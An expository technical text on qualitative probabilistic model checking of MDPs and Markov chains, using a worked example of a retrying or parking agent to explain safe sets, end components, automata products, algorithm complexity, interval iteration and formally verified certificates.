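Uncontrollable choices needn't be hostile. Forejt and colleagues list several uses for them, including components whose behaviour is unknown and parts of a system too complex to model in detail. In Baier's example, two processes compete for a shared resource, and a coin toss decides between them if both are waiting. Suppose process 2 is waiting and process 1 isn't. The probability that process 2 gets the resource within three steps is 1 if process 2 moves next, but 1/2 if process 1 moves next and joins the queue. The model gives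 no probability for which process moves next, so an analyst who wants a guarantee has to use 1/2.

A certificate is evidence that lets someone else check a verdict without repeating the whole analysis. If the designer controls the choices, a certificate of safety lists the states of a closed safe set that contains the starting state, with one or more permitted actions for each. For the running example, the list could be "work" in W, "park" in D, and "wait" or "resume" in P. The checker confirms that no listed state is bad and that no permitted action leads out of the list. The certificate holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so a language model could do the choosing. It gives no guarantee if the agent takes other actions, so designers may want a safety filter to block them.

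If somebody else controls the choices, or nobody knows how the agent will choose, the certificate has to be a set of good states that includes the starting state and that no available action can leave. The running example has no such set as long as "retry" is available. The designer has to remove that action unless they trust the agent to follow an instruction not to use it.

Certificates of failure differ in the same way. Every policy violates almost surely if the states can be numbered so that the bad ones have 0 and every action in every good state has some possible outcome with a lower number. Without "park", D can have the number 1 and W the number 2. Whatever the agent does, it has a chance of moving down, so the block argument shows that it almost surely reaches 0. An attacker can force a violation almost surely from any numbered state if some action in each numbered good state has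 such an outcome and never leads to a state without a number.

Real systems often mix the two kinds of choice. Suppose the designer controls what the agent does in D, but a customer decides whether a parked agent waits or resumes. Chatterjee and colleagues call a model with two opposing players and no randomness a game graph. The idea of a closed safe set still applies when choices are mixed, but at least one action must stay in the set at each state where the designer chooses, and every action must stay in the set at each state where the customer chooses. {W, D, P} meets this requirement because both of the customer's options stay in the set. If the customer chose the action in D, the set would fail because a hostile customer could keep choosing "retry".

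Certificates of safety would hold even if an opponent, rather than chance, chose the outcomes of actions, because they require every possible outcome to be acceptable. Certificates of failure depend on the outcomes being random. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with three points. The first leads to the second, and the second leads either back to the first or on to the target. If chance decides at the second point, the system almost surely reaches the target. If an opponent decides, it can send the system back every time, so the system never reaches the target. The leaky agent has the same structure, with V as the target. The proof that it will almost surely violate its requirement therefore needs the result of each retry to be random, with a chance of failure that doesn't shrink towards zero. The proof that an agent is safe if it always parks needs only a correct list of what can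 happen.

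## What if the requirement is more than a list of bad states?

Suppose an operator lets the agent in the running example retry, but not twice in a row. A retry always takes the agent out of D, so "twice in a row" means on two successive visits to D, with no parking in between. No single state in the example corresponds to breaking this rule, because D is the same state whether or not the agent retried on its last visit. The analyst can fix this by adding that information to the state. Breaking the rule then means reaching a bad state, so the graph tests from the last two sections apply.

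### A memory that runs beside the model

A finite automaton can supply the missing history. It has finitely many states and changes state according to each symbol it reads. The automaton for the retry rule reads the agent's actions and has two memory states, "clear" and "used". It starts in "clear", moves to "used" when the agent retries, and returns to "clear" when the agent parks. If the agent retries again before parking, the automaton moves to a third state, "breach", and stays there.

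The product of a model and an automaton is a model whose states are pairs of a model state and an automaton state. At every step the model moves at random as before, and the automaton updates its state. If we count all pairs that contain breach as one state, the product for the running example has seven reachable states.

| Product state | Actions and where they lead |
|---|---|
| (W, clear) | work: (W, clear) 0.98, (D, clear) 0.02 |
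| (D, clear) | retry: (W, used) 0.95, (V, used) 0.05; park: (P, clear) |
| (P, clear) | wait: (P, clear); resume: (W, clear) |
| (W, used) | work: (W, used) 0.98, (D, used) 0.02 |
| (D, used) | retry: breach; park: (P, clear) |
| (V, used) | absorbing |
| breach | absorbing |

The agent can't reach (V, clear) or (P, used), since only a retry leads to V and parking always clears the memory.

Breach is the only bad state here. An agent that always retries ends in either breach or (V, used). Its first retry leads to V with probability 0.05, which ends the run, so it breaks the rule with probability 0.95. No policy has a higher probability, since an agent must get through one retry without reaching V before it can break the rule with another.

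An agent never breaks the rule if it retries when the memory is clear, parks when the memory is used, and always resumes work. It still reaches V almost surely, because each retry has the same 0.05 risk. This policy needs memory in the original model but is memoryless in the product. If the operator wants the agent to avoid V as well, the analyst marks (V, used) as bad too, and parking becomes the only safe action in D.

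The same construction works whenever every violation shows up in some finite stretch of the run and a finite automaton can recognise those stretches. Parker (2011), in *Automata-based properties*, calls such requirements regular safety properties. In Parker's example, each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues for another step. The system starts again after a failure and stops after a success. An attempt therefore ends in failure with probability 0.01/0.99 = 1/99. The requirement allows at most two failures, so the automaton counts failures up to three. The system meets the requirement with probability 1 − (1/99)³, or about 0.999999.

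### Once, for a while, or forever

So far, a single entry into a bad state has counted as failure, so the analyst could make bad states absorbing. But an operator who repairs the agent after each violation may want to know whether the violations ever stop, and the analyst must then keep the transitions out of V. We say that bad states recur forever if the run enters them infinitely often, and that they stop recurring if it enters them only finitely many times, possibly zero.

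Suppose operators restart the leaky agent in W after every violation. W, D and V then form one bottom component, so the agent almost surely violates the requirement infinitely often. Now suppose that at each restart the operators also have a 0.1 chance of finding and removing the fault. Once they remove it, the agent continues in W* or D*, which are copies of W and D with no arrow to V. The agent still recovers from every violation, but the violations almost surely stop, after ten on average. It therefore almost surely satisfies "violations stop", even though it almost surely fails "no violation ever happens".

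| Version, with restarts from V | Bottom components reachable from W | V at least once | V recurs forever | V stops recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | {W, D} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky | {W, D, V} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaky, fault sometimes found | {W*, D*} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parking | {P} | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

A run in a finite chain almost surely visits every state of some bottom component infinitely often, so the last two columns depend only on whether that component contains V. The same reasoning applies to end components in an MDP, because the states and actions that a run repeats forever almost surely form an end component. The table below gives the tests for an MDP, which also work for a chain because its end components are its bottom components.

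| Event | Almost sure under every policy exactly when |
|---|---|
| A bad state is entered at least once | No path of good states leads to an end component without bad states |
| Bad states recur forever | No path at all leads to an end component without bad states |
| Bad states stop recurring | No path leads to an end component that contains a bad state |

The test for entering a bad state once and the test for returning to bad states forever differ only in the paths they consider. The violations can still stop if the agent can reach a safe end component, even if every path there passes through V.

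Looking only at maximal end components can give the wrong answer about whether violations can stop. If we add a "restart" action from V to W in the running example, all four states, including V, form a single MEC, yet an agent that always parks stays in {W, D, P} forever. The analyst should delete the bad states first, then look for end components in what is left.

### Requirements on endless behaviour

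An operator may also want the agent to keep working, for example by returning to W infinitely often. No finite record can show that the agent has violated this requirement, because an agent that has been parked for a year may still resume tomorrow. An automaton for such a requirement reads an infinite run, which has no final state, so whether it accepts the run depends on which of its states it visits infinitely often.

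Deterministic Rabin automata are a common choice. Their acceptance condition is a list of pairs of sets of states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the states in one set only finitely often and some state in the other set infinitely often. These automata can express every requirement that linear temporal logic (LTL) can.

The analyst builds the product as before and looks for its accepting end components. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains at least one state that has to recur and no state that has to stop recurring. Baier and colleagues prove that the highest probability of meeting the requirement under any policy equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. This holds because an agent that reaches one can stay there and keep visiting all of its states, and a run that meets the requirement almost surely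 settles in one. To find the lowest probability over all policies, the analyst computes the highest probability of meeting the opposite requirement and subtracts it from 1.

In the running example with "restart" added, one such requirement is that V stops recurring and W recurs forever. Checking it needs no memory beyond the model's own state, so we can look for accepting end components in the model itself. {W, D, P} with "work", "park" and "resume" is accepting. {P} with "wait" isn't, because it doesn't contain W, so the requirement rules out an agent that stays safe by parking for good. The agent can reach {W, D, P}, so the highest probability of meeting the requirement is 1. Without "resume", every end component that contains W also contains V, and the highest probability is 0.

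### Why the automaton must not guess too early

An automaton is deterministic if each symbol leads to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Nondeterministic automata are often much smaller than equivalent deterministic ones, but Baier and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward way to assign transition probabilities to their product with a model.

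In the parking version, P and V are absorbing and the agent almost surely ends in one of them, so it meets the requirement "end in P or end in V" with probability 1. Suppose an automaton guesses at the start which of the two it will be. It accepts every run that ends in P or V, since one of the two guesses is right. But if we treat the guess as a choice in the product, it has to be made before chance has decided where the agent ends. The better guess is P, which is right with probability 0.9, so the product gives 0.9 instead of 1.

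For Markov chains, this problem can be avoided if the automaton is unambiguous, meaning that every run has at most one right guess. The analyst can then add the probabilities that the different guesses are right, here 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. This fails for MDPs because different guesses may require different policies. In the running example, one policy reaches V almost surely and another parks for good almost surely, so the sum is 2.

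For MDPs, a useful compromise is an automaton that is deterministic in the limit, meaning that it makes no more guesses once it has visited an accepting state. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis show how to turn any nondeterministic automaton with n states into one of this kind with 2^O(n) states. The automaton that guesses between P and V at the start is already deterministic in the limit. Its product still gives 0.9, but it correctly shows that the probability is above zero. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis therefore build an automaton for the runs that break the requirement and ask only whether some policy gives those runs a positive probability.

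Finding exact probabilities requires a more careful construction. An automaton that can delay its guess until the agent has reached P or V gives the exact probability. *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, translates a formula into an automaton with two parts. The nondeterministic part tracks what the rest of the run must satisfy. At some point it guesses which "always" statements in the formula hold from then on, and jumps to a deterministic part that checks the guess. The paper proves that the product of any finite MDP with this automaton gives the correct maximum probability of satisfying the formula. Automata with this property are now called "good for MDPs", a name that appears in the title of *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

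### What the test costs

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis determined how hard it is to decide whether a system meets a temporal-logic requirement with probability 1. An MDP must do so under every policy.

| Model | Time in the size of the model | Time in the length of the formula | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | Linear | Exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP | Quadratic | Doubly exponential | Complete for doubly exponential time |

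PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length n, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Doubly exponential time means a number of steps like 2^(2^n).

Their method for chains uses no automaton. It takes an innermost temporal statement in the formula, such as "the agent keeps out of V until it parks", and sorts the states, as described earlier, by whether the statement's probability from each state is 1, 0 or strictly between. It splits each state in the last group into two copies, one for runs that will make the statement true and one for runs that won't. A label on the states can then replace the statement. Each replacement at most doubles the size of the chain, so a formula with k temporal operators makes the chain at most 2^k times as large. Computing the formula's exact probability, rather than deciding whether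 it is 1, takes time polynomial in the model and exponential in the formula.

For MDPs, translating the formula into an automaton adds one exponential to the running time, and making that automaton deterministic in the limit adds another. The running time is quadratic in the size of the model because the algorithm may repeat a linear pass over the graph up to once per state.

Every method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis prove this with an MDP in which the policy has to write out, step by step, a computation that uses exponentially much memory. After each step, the MDP picks a memory cell at random and the policy has to repeat its contents, which a short formula can check. If the policy writes a step incorrectly, there is a positive chance that the test picks a cell with an error. The formula also requires the computation to restart infinitely often,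 so a policy that keeps making errors almost surely fails a test. Deciding whether any policy can satisfy the formula is therefore as hard as working out the result of the computation.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis note that models tend to be large and requirements short, which makes these bounds less discouraging. An analyst can also write a small deterministic automaton by hand. The one for the retry rule has three states, so the product is at most three times as large as the model, and the graph analysis takes time polynomial in the product's size.

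The usual method for Markov chains is still to build a product with a deterministic automaton and find its accepting bottom components. Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata*, replace the single automaton with a family of automata that can be exponentially smaller. One member of the family forms a product with the chain, and the others determine which bottom components of that product are good. Their algorithm takes time polynomial in the sizes of the chain and the family. Translating an LTL formula into a family of deterministic automata can still cause a doubly exponential blowup. The blowup is only singly exponential if the family may contain unambiguous automata and the member that forms the product may be nondeterministic. The complexity of checking a chain against such a general family remains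 open.

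## How is the verdict computed, and how can someone else check it?

A model with a million states is too large to check by eye, so a program has to search its graph. The searches are simple, and for Markov chains they take about as long as reading in the model. MDPs take more work, mostly because the program has to find the end components. Since the program may contain mistakes, it should also produce evidence that another person, or a much simpler program, can check.

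### Searching a Markov chain

For a Markov chain with absorbing bad states, three passes over the transition graph are enough.

1. Find the strongly connected components and keep the bottom ones.
2. Search backwards from the bad states, following the arrows against their direction, and mark every state found.
3. Search backwards in the same way from the good bottom components.

Every state has a route to some bottom component, so at least one of the backward searches finds each state. If only the search from the bad states finds a state, its probability of violation is 1. If only the search from the good components finds it, the probability is 0. If both do, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. In the parking version, both searches find W and D. The leaky version has no good bottom component to search from, so W and D get probability 1.

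Tarjan's algorithm finds all the components in a single depth-first search, whereas finding them separately could take a full pass for each one. The search follows each path as far as it goes before backing up, and for each state it records the earliest state on the current path that can be reached from there. It handles every state and arrow a fixed number of times, so its running time is linear in the size of the graph.

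The program can skip the component search if it only needs to know whether a bad state is ever reached. The search from the bad states misses exactly the states that have probability 0 of reaching one, and the other backward search can start from those. The program does need the components to answer questions about what recurs forever.

If a state's probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the program still has to solve linear equations to find it. *DTMC Model Checking by Path Abstraction Revisited* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2025) studies a method that does this piece by piece, replacing all the routes through a group of states with direct transitions that have the same total probability. In the parking version, replacing the routes through W and D leaves W with a transition to V of probability 0.1 and one to P of probability 0.9. The 2010 version of the method works only if every state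 in the group has a route out of the group, so the user must first deal with the bottom components. Hartmanns and Modderman remove this restriction, but their algorithm still has to identify the states that can't get out.

### Finding the largest closed safe set

In an MDP, some policy avoids violation for certain exactly when the agent starts in the largest closed safe set. You can find this set by starting with all the good states and repeatedly deleting any state in which every action might lead outside the current set, until no such state remains.

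Each remaining state still has an action that leads only to remaining states, so together they form a closed safe set. It is the largest one because the procedure never deletes a state of any closed safe set. Every state in such a set has an action that stays in the set, so the procedure could delete it only after deleting another state of the set, and therefore it never deletes a first one.

In the running example with all its actions, the procedure deletes nothing. D keeps "park", which leads only to P, and W and P also have safe actions. If "park" is removed, the procedure first deletes D, because its only remaining action might lead to V. It then deletes W, because "work" might lead to D, and only P remains.

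A program can do this in linear time by keeping, for each state, a count of the actions that still lead only to remaining states. When it deletes a state, it goes through the arrows into that state, strikes out the actions they belong to and lowers the counts, so it handles each arrow only once. *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2021) calls the bad states together with the deleted ones the random attractor of the bad states.

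Two of the other qualitative questions need only one more backward search each. The largest probability of violation is 0 for the states that a backward search from the bad states does not reach. The smallest probability is 1 for the states that a backward search from the largest closed safe set does not reach. Deciding whether the largest probability is 1 is harder, and the usual method is to find the maximal end components.

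### Finding the maximal end components

The basic algorithm for finding MECs follows their definition closely.

1. Find the strongly connected components of the graph, using the arrows of all remaining actions.
2. Delete every action that might lead out of its state's component.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left, and every action that might lead to a deleted state, until there are no more to delete.
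4. If anything has changed, start again.

An end component is strongly connected, so it always lies inside one of the strongly connected components the algorithm finds. None of its actions can leave it, so the algorithm never deletes any part of it. When the algorithm has nothing left to delete, every remaining component is strongly connected and no action leads out of it. Each one is therefore an end component, and no larger end component can contain it.

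The table shows the algorithm on the running example, with and without "resume".

| | All actions | Without "resume" |
|---|---|---|
| Components found | {W, D, P}, {V} | {W, D}, {P}, {V} |
| Actions that might leave | "retry" | "retry" and "park" |
| Further deletions | None | D, then "work", then W |
| Components found next | {W, D, P}, {V} | {P}, {V} |
| MECs | {W, D, P}, {V} | {P}, {V} |

Without "resume", nothing leads back from P, so "park" leaves its component and is removed. D then has no actions left, and W's only action can lead to D, so both states are removed.

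Given the MECs, a program can decide in linear time whether some policy violates almost surely, as Chatterjee and colleagues note. It merges each MEC into a single state that keeps only the actions that might leave. This doesn't change the largest probability of violation, because an agent inside a MEC can almost surely reach any of its exits. Under any policy, a run of the merged model almost surely ends in a bad state or in a safe dead end, which is a merged state with no exit. So some policy violates almost surely exactly when it can avoid the safe dead ends for certain, and the deletion procedure for closed safe sets checks whether such a policy exists. Without "resume", the only safe dead end is P. An agent that always retries never goes there, so the largest probability of violation is 1.

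### How fast can a program find them?

The running time depends on how many times the algorithm has to start again. Imagine a row of rooms where a robot can either stay where it is or choose "move", which takes it at random to the room on its left or right. If it moves from the last room, it might also fall down the stairs, and then it can't come back. At first all the rooms form one component. The algorithm deletes "move" in the last room, which cuts that room off from the others. "Move" in the room before it can now lead out of its component, so the algorithm deletes that in the next round, and so on. With 1,000 rooms, this takes about 1,000 rounds.

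Let n be the number of vertices, counting one for each state and one for each action, and let m be the number of arrows. Each round takes O(m) time and deletes at least one vertex, so the classical algorithm takes O(nm) time.

Chatterjee and Henzinger's *Faster and dynamic algorithms for maximal end-component decomposition and related graph problems* (2011) reduced the bound to O(m^1.5), and by 2014 they had added an O(n²) algorithm. A program can choose whichever has the lower bound for its model, so the combined bound is O(min(n², m^1.5)).

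The O(m^1.5) algorithm avoids searching the whole graph again after a small change. When deletions split a component, every new bottom component contains a state that has just lost an arrow. The program starts a search from each such state, advances the searches in step, and stops when one finds a bottom component. That component is a MEC, so the program can remove it for good. If more than √m arrows have disappeared since the last full search, the program does a full search instead. There are at most about √m full searches, each taking O(m) time, so together they take O(m^1.5). Every other round runs at most √m searches, and its running time is at most proportional to √m times the number of arrows in the component it removes. Each arrow is removed only once, so these rounds also take O(m^1.5) in total. In the row of rooms, each round now takes a single short search from the room that has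 just lost its "move" action.

*Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) gives a randomised algorithm whose expected running time is linear in m apart from logarithmic factors. It uses a data structure that tracks the components as the program deletes arrows, which takes O(m log⁴ n) expected time in total. When a component splits, the program examines only the arrows that touch the smaller parts. Each smaller part is at most half as large as the old component, so a state can be in a smaller part at most log₂ n times.

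For a model with a million vertices and ten million arrows, nm is 10^13, m^1.5 is about 3 × 10^10, and m log⁴ n is about 1.6 × 10^12. If we ignore constant factors, the log⁴ n factor makes the near-linear algorithm slower than the O(m^1.5) one until a model has trillions of arrows.

Developers of model checkers have been slow to adopt the faster algorithms. In *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs* (2025), Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich suggest that the 2011 algorithm is too complicated to implement, and their own code uses the basic method.

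The basic method also works for robust models, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie within given limits. A transition may be possible under some of the permitted probabilities and impossible under others. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) finds the MECs of such models by alternating component searches with deletions, as before, but uses linear programs to decide which transitions are possible. It needs O(s³) linear programs for a model with s states, so the whole computation still takes polynomial time.

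### Working with whole sets of states

All these algorithms handle states one at a time, which is impossible if the model doesn't fit in memory. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion states. Symbolic algorithms store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which test one variable after another and can be small even when the set is large. For example, the set of all states in which the tenth variable is "no" needs only one test.

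A symbolic algorithm works with sets of states and can't access individual arrows. It can combine sets, find all the states with an arrow into a given set, and find all the states that arrows from the set lead to. Researchers measure its running time by the number of these operations and its memory by the number of sets it stores.

| Algorithm | Symbolic operations | Sets stored |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | O(n²) | O(log n) |
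| Lock-step (2018) | O(n√m) | O(√m) |
| Separator (2021) | n^1.5, up to logarithmic factors | √n, up to logarithmic factors |

The lock-step algorithm, from *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018), adapts searches that advance in step. The 2021 algorithm by Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues removes a thin layer of states from a long component so that the rest splits into small pieces. It can also use more operations to save memory.

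*INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) improves on the basic algorithm but not on its worst-case bound. Symbolic component searches usually pick a state v and compute the set F of all states reachable from it. They then find v's component inside F and treat the rest of F and the states outside F separately. No route leads out of F, so an action that might lead from outside F into it can't belong to any end component. The basic algorithm keeps such actions until it has found all the components, whereas INTERLEAVE deletes them as soon as it has computed F.

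In the running example without "resume", if the search starts at P, then F is {P}, which is a MEC. INTERLEAVE immediately deletes "park", because it leads into F from outside. If the search continues at V, it finds the MEC {V} and deletes "retry", after which D, "work" and W are removed. The basic algorithm would first have computed the component {W, D} and then taken it apart.

Bansal and Singh built INTERLEAVE into the model checker Storm and compared it with the basic and lock-step algorithms, also in Storm. They used 368 of the 379 MDP benchmarks in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection, leaving out the 11 that Storm doesn't support. Each run had a four-minute limit, and the library that handles the diagrams had 4 GB of memory.

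| Algorithm | Benchmarks solved | Average speedup of INTERLEAVE |
|---|---|---|
| INTERLEAVE | 168 | – |
| Basic | 149 | 3.81 times |
| Lock-step | 128 | 6.41 times |

INTERLEAVE solved every benchmark that either of the others did, and it generally used fewer symbolic operations and less memory. It was slower than the basic algorithm on 24 benchmarks and slower than lock-step on two. The speedups are averages of ratios, so a few very large ratios can raise them a lot. The lock-step algorithm has a better worst-case bound than the other two but solved the fewest benchmarks, which suggests that the worst-case bound is a poor predictor of performance here. None of the three solved the remaining 200 benchmarks within the time limit.

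Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich point out that the models in this collection rarely contain an end component with more than one state. The comparison therefore mostly measures how quickly each algorithm determines that a model has few or no such components. A model of an agent that can work indefinitely would typically have large end components, and the algorithms might rank differently on it.

### Why numerical tools need the graph

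A user who wants the actual probability still needs the graph analysis. The usual numerical method, value iteration, starts with a value of 1 for each bad state and 0 for all others, then repeatedly replaces each good state's value with the average over its possible next states, using the best action if there is a choice. After k rounds, the values are the probabilities of a violation within k steps, which rise towards the true answer as k grows.

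Many tools used to stop value iteration when the values hardly changed from one round to the next. Suppose we do this for the leaky agent with a one-in-a-million chance of going from D to V, and stop when every value changes by less than a millionth. After the first round, D has the value 0.000001 and W has 0. In the next round only W changes, by 0.00000002, so the program stops and reports a near-zero probability of violation. The true probability is 1, as a backward search shows at once.

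Interval iteration avoids this mistake by also computing an upper bound. It runs the same updates a second time, with every value starting at 1 except in states known to be safe forever. The true probability lies between the two sets of values, so the program can stop when they are close together. But the upper values converge to the true probabilities only if the equations have just one solution, and end components can give them more than one.

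A variation on the running example has a loop of two states, D and P. In D, the agent can park, which takes it to P, or gamble. From P it can only go back to D. Gambling leads to V with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a state where the agent is switched off for good. The agent can gamble only once, so the largest probability of violation is 0.5. If d and p are the values of D and P, the equations are p = d and d = max(p, 0.5), and every shared value from 0.5 to 1 solves them. The upper values start at 1 and stay there, because each state takes its value from the other. The lower values start at 0 and rise only to 0.5, so the gap between the two never falls below 0.5.

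The program has to merge D and P. Marking the states with probability 0 was enough for Markov chains, but it doesn't help here because neither D nor P has probability 0. The merged state's only remaining action is to gamble, so its equation is d = 0.5.

For the smallest probability of reaching a bad state, the same model gives p = d and d = min(p, 0.5), which hold for any shared value from 0 to 0.5. The true value is 0, because the agent can alternate between D and P forever. When computing the smallest probability, the program can assign 0 to every end component without bad states and merge them all into one safe state.

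Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prove that interval iteration converges after this preparation. In the prepared model, every policy almost surely reaches either the bad final state or the safe one. If there is some chance of reaching a final state within I steps from any state under any policy, that chance is at least η^I, where η is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The gap between the two sets of values is therefore at most (1 − η^I)^k after kI steps, by the same block argument that proved the theorem about bottom components. Kohlen and colleagues note that the method usually converges much faster.

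### Programs with proofs

Kohlen and colleagues give several reasons not to trust a model checker blindly. One published replacement for value iteration had a mistake in its pseudocode that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models. Another method was correct, but its implementation failed to converge on some inputs. Rounding errors can also turn a correct "yes" into a wrong "no".

One remedy is to prove the program correct with a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich did this for the basic MEC algorithm in Isabelle/HOL. They proved an abstract description correct, then refined it step by step into efficient low-level code, proving at each step that the new version still did what the old one did. The algorithm builds on the component search they had already verified in *Fast Verified SCCs for Probabilistic Model Checking*.

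Their version takes each bottom component it finds as a finished MEC and removes it immediately. This also makes it easy to prove termination, because every non-empty graph has a bottom component, so each round removes at least one state. Without "resume", for example, it finds {P} and {V} in the first round and needs further rounds only to remove D and W.

The verified code was added to the existing model checker mcsta and run on 61 benchmarks, including some with more interesting end components than the standard collection offers. It was about as fast as the unverified code it replaced. The unverified code used 8.2% more memory on average and crashed on one model that the verified code could handle.

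Kohlen and colleagues did the same for interval iteration. Their code always rounds the lower values down and the upper values up, so the true probability stays between them. On 49 benchmarks with between one million and 100 million states, it was about as fast as the unverified versions and always brought the two bounds to within a millionth of each other. Some of the code around it still lacked a proof, including the step that merges the end components. A mistake in that code could give the verified program the wrong model to solve.

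### Certificates with numbers

The alternative is to leave the model checker unverified but make it produce a certificate with each answer. Then only the program that checks certificates has to be correct, and it can be much simpler. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents such certificates for any finite MDP. For the qualitative questions, the certificates use ranking functions, which assign each state a whole number or infinity as its rank. The checker only has to compare each state's rank with the ranks of its possible next states.

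The simplest ranking function shows that the smallest probability of violation is positive. It is the numbering used earlier to certify that every policy fails, except that a state may now have infinite rank, which means that nothing is claimed about that state and the checker can skip it. In each good state of finite rank, every action must have a possible outcome with a lower rank. To show that the largest probability is positive, only one action in each of these states needs such an outcome.

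For the running example without "park", D and W keep their earlier numbers and P gets an infinite rank.

| State | Rank | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | V is bad |
| D | 1 | "Retry", the only action, might lead to V, which has rank 0 |
| W | 2 | "Work", the only action, might lead to D, which has rank 1 |
| P | ∞ | Nothing |

The procedure for closed safe sets deleted D and W in order of rank, so a program gets this certificate without extra computation. A finite rank alone shows only that the probability of violation is above 0. Violation is almost sure from W because every state the agent can reach from W has a finite rank.

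To show that a probability is 0, the checker reverses the comparison, so that the ranks become lower bounds on the distance to a bad state. An infinite lower bound means the agent can avoid bad states forever. For the smallest probability, every state with infinite rank must have an action that leads only to states with infinite rank. These states then form a closed safe set. In the running example with all its actions, one such set is {W, D, P}.

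### Why "not almost sure" is harder

Certifying that a violation isn't almost sure is harder. The agent must have some chance of reaching a state from which it is safe forever. A ranking of the states by their distance from such a state is difficult to check, because the checker is given the bad states but not the states that are safe forever. If it required every state to have a possible next state of lower rank, even P in the parking version would fail, since P's only next state is itself.

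Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues solve this by requiring a drop in rank only when the possible next states have different ranks. Bad states now have infinite rank. In a Markov chain, if all the possible next states have the same rank, a state's rank must be at least that rank, and if their ranks differ, it must be at least one more than the lowest of them. In an MDP, some action must meet this condition if the claim is about the smallest probability, and every action must if it is about the largest.

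If a state has a finite rank, a violation from it isn't almost sure. From such a state, either all possible next states have the same rank, which is no higher than the current one, or there is some chance that the rank falls. The rank can fall only finitely many times, so there is a positive chance of reaching a point after which it can never rise. Bad states have infinite rank, so they can't be reached from there.

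In the parking version we can give P rank 0 and both D and W rank 1. P leads only to itself, so its rank doesn't have to drop. D can lead to W, P or V, with ranks 1, 0 and infinity, so it needs a rank of at least 0 + 1 = 1, which it has. W leads to W and D, which both have rank 1, so rank 1 is enough for W. All three states pass, so the violation isn't almost sure.

The leaky version has no such certificate, as expected. D leads to W and V, whose ranks differ, so the rank of D must be at least one more than the rank of W. W leads to itself and D, so its successors also have different ranks, and W has the lower one. The rank of W must therefore be at least one more than itself, which is impossible for a finite number.

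Once equal ranks are allowed, the ranks have more than one exact solution, because giving every state an infinite rank always satisfies the rules. So the checker can't reverse the comparison to show that a violation is almost sure, as it did to show that a probability is 0. Doing so would make it accept infinite ranks in the parking version, where the probability of a violation is only 0.1.

### Certifying that the probability is one

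For almost sure violation, the certificate combines ranks with a probability for each state. The claimed probabilities are valid upper bounds if one round of value iteration doesn't increase any of them. For lower bounds, the update must not decrease any of them, but this condition isn't sufficient. For example, the sealed version's equations hold whenever W and D have the same value, so the claim that both have probability 1 passes the test even though the true probability is 0.

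Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues therefore require every good state with a claimed probability above 0 to have a finite rank of the simplest kind. In the sealed version, W and D have no route to V, so they can't have such a rank. In the example without "park", the claimed probabilities are 1 for W, D and V and 0 for P, and the table gives the ranks. The updates give 0.98 + 0.02 = 1 for W and 0.95 + 0.05 = 1 for D, so the checker accepts that every policy violates almost surely.

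Lower bounds on the largest probability need more care because of end components. For example, somebody could claim a probability of 1 for both D and P in the earlier loop where the agent can park or gamble. The update doesn't decrease these values. D can also reach V by gambling, so D could have rank 1 and P rank 2. A careless checker would accept the claim, although the true value is 0.5.

The claimed value of 1 depends on parking, while the finite rank depends on gambling. The certificate therefore allows a rank to use only those actions under which the claimed value doesn't fall. Gambling gives 0.5, so only parking counts, and parking never leads to V. No finite ranks exist, and the checker rejects the claim. If the claimed value is 0.5, gambling counts, and the ranks 1 and 2 are valid.

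### What the checker did in practice

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, and generated a checker from the proofs. The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding errors can't affect its result. They also extended Storm to produce certificates, and report that checking them helped them find mistakes in their own code.

The tests covered 447 benchmark models, including 71 added because the standard collection has no end components of the troublesome kind. Each run had 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. Between them, an exact method and a version of interval iteration produced correct certificates for 396 of the models. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because rounding errors moved some values very slightly in the wrong direction. Always rounding towards the safe side made more certificates valid, as did mixing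 each new value with the old one.

Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as the exact method alone, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as interval iteration alone. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually timed out above ten million. Checking a certificate with the verified checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to a million, much of it spent reading the files.

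The proofs cover only the checker's reasoning about a list of states and transitions, not the program that builds this list from the user's description of the system or the code that writes and reads the files. If the program leaves out a transition, the checker will accept a valid certificate for the wrong graph.

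## How soon does a certain violation come?

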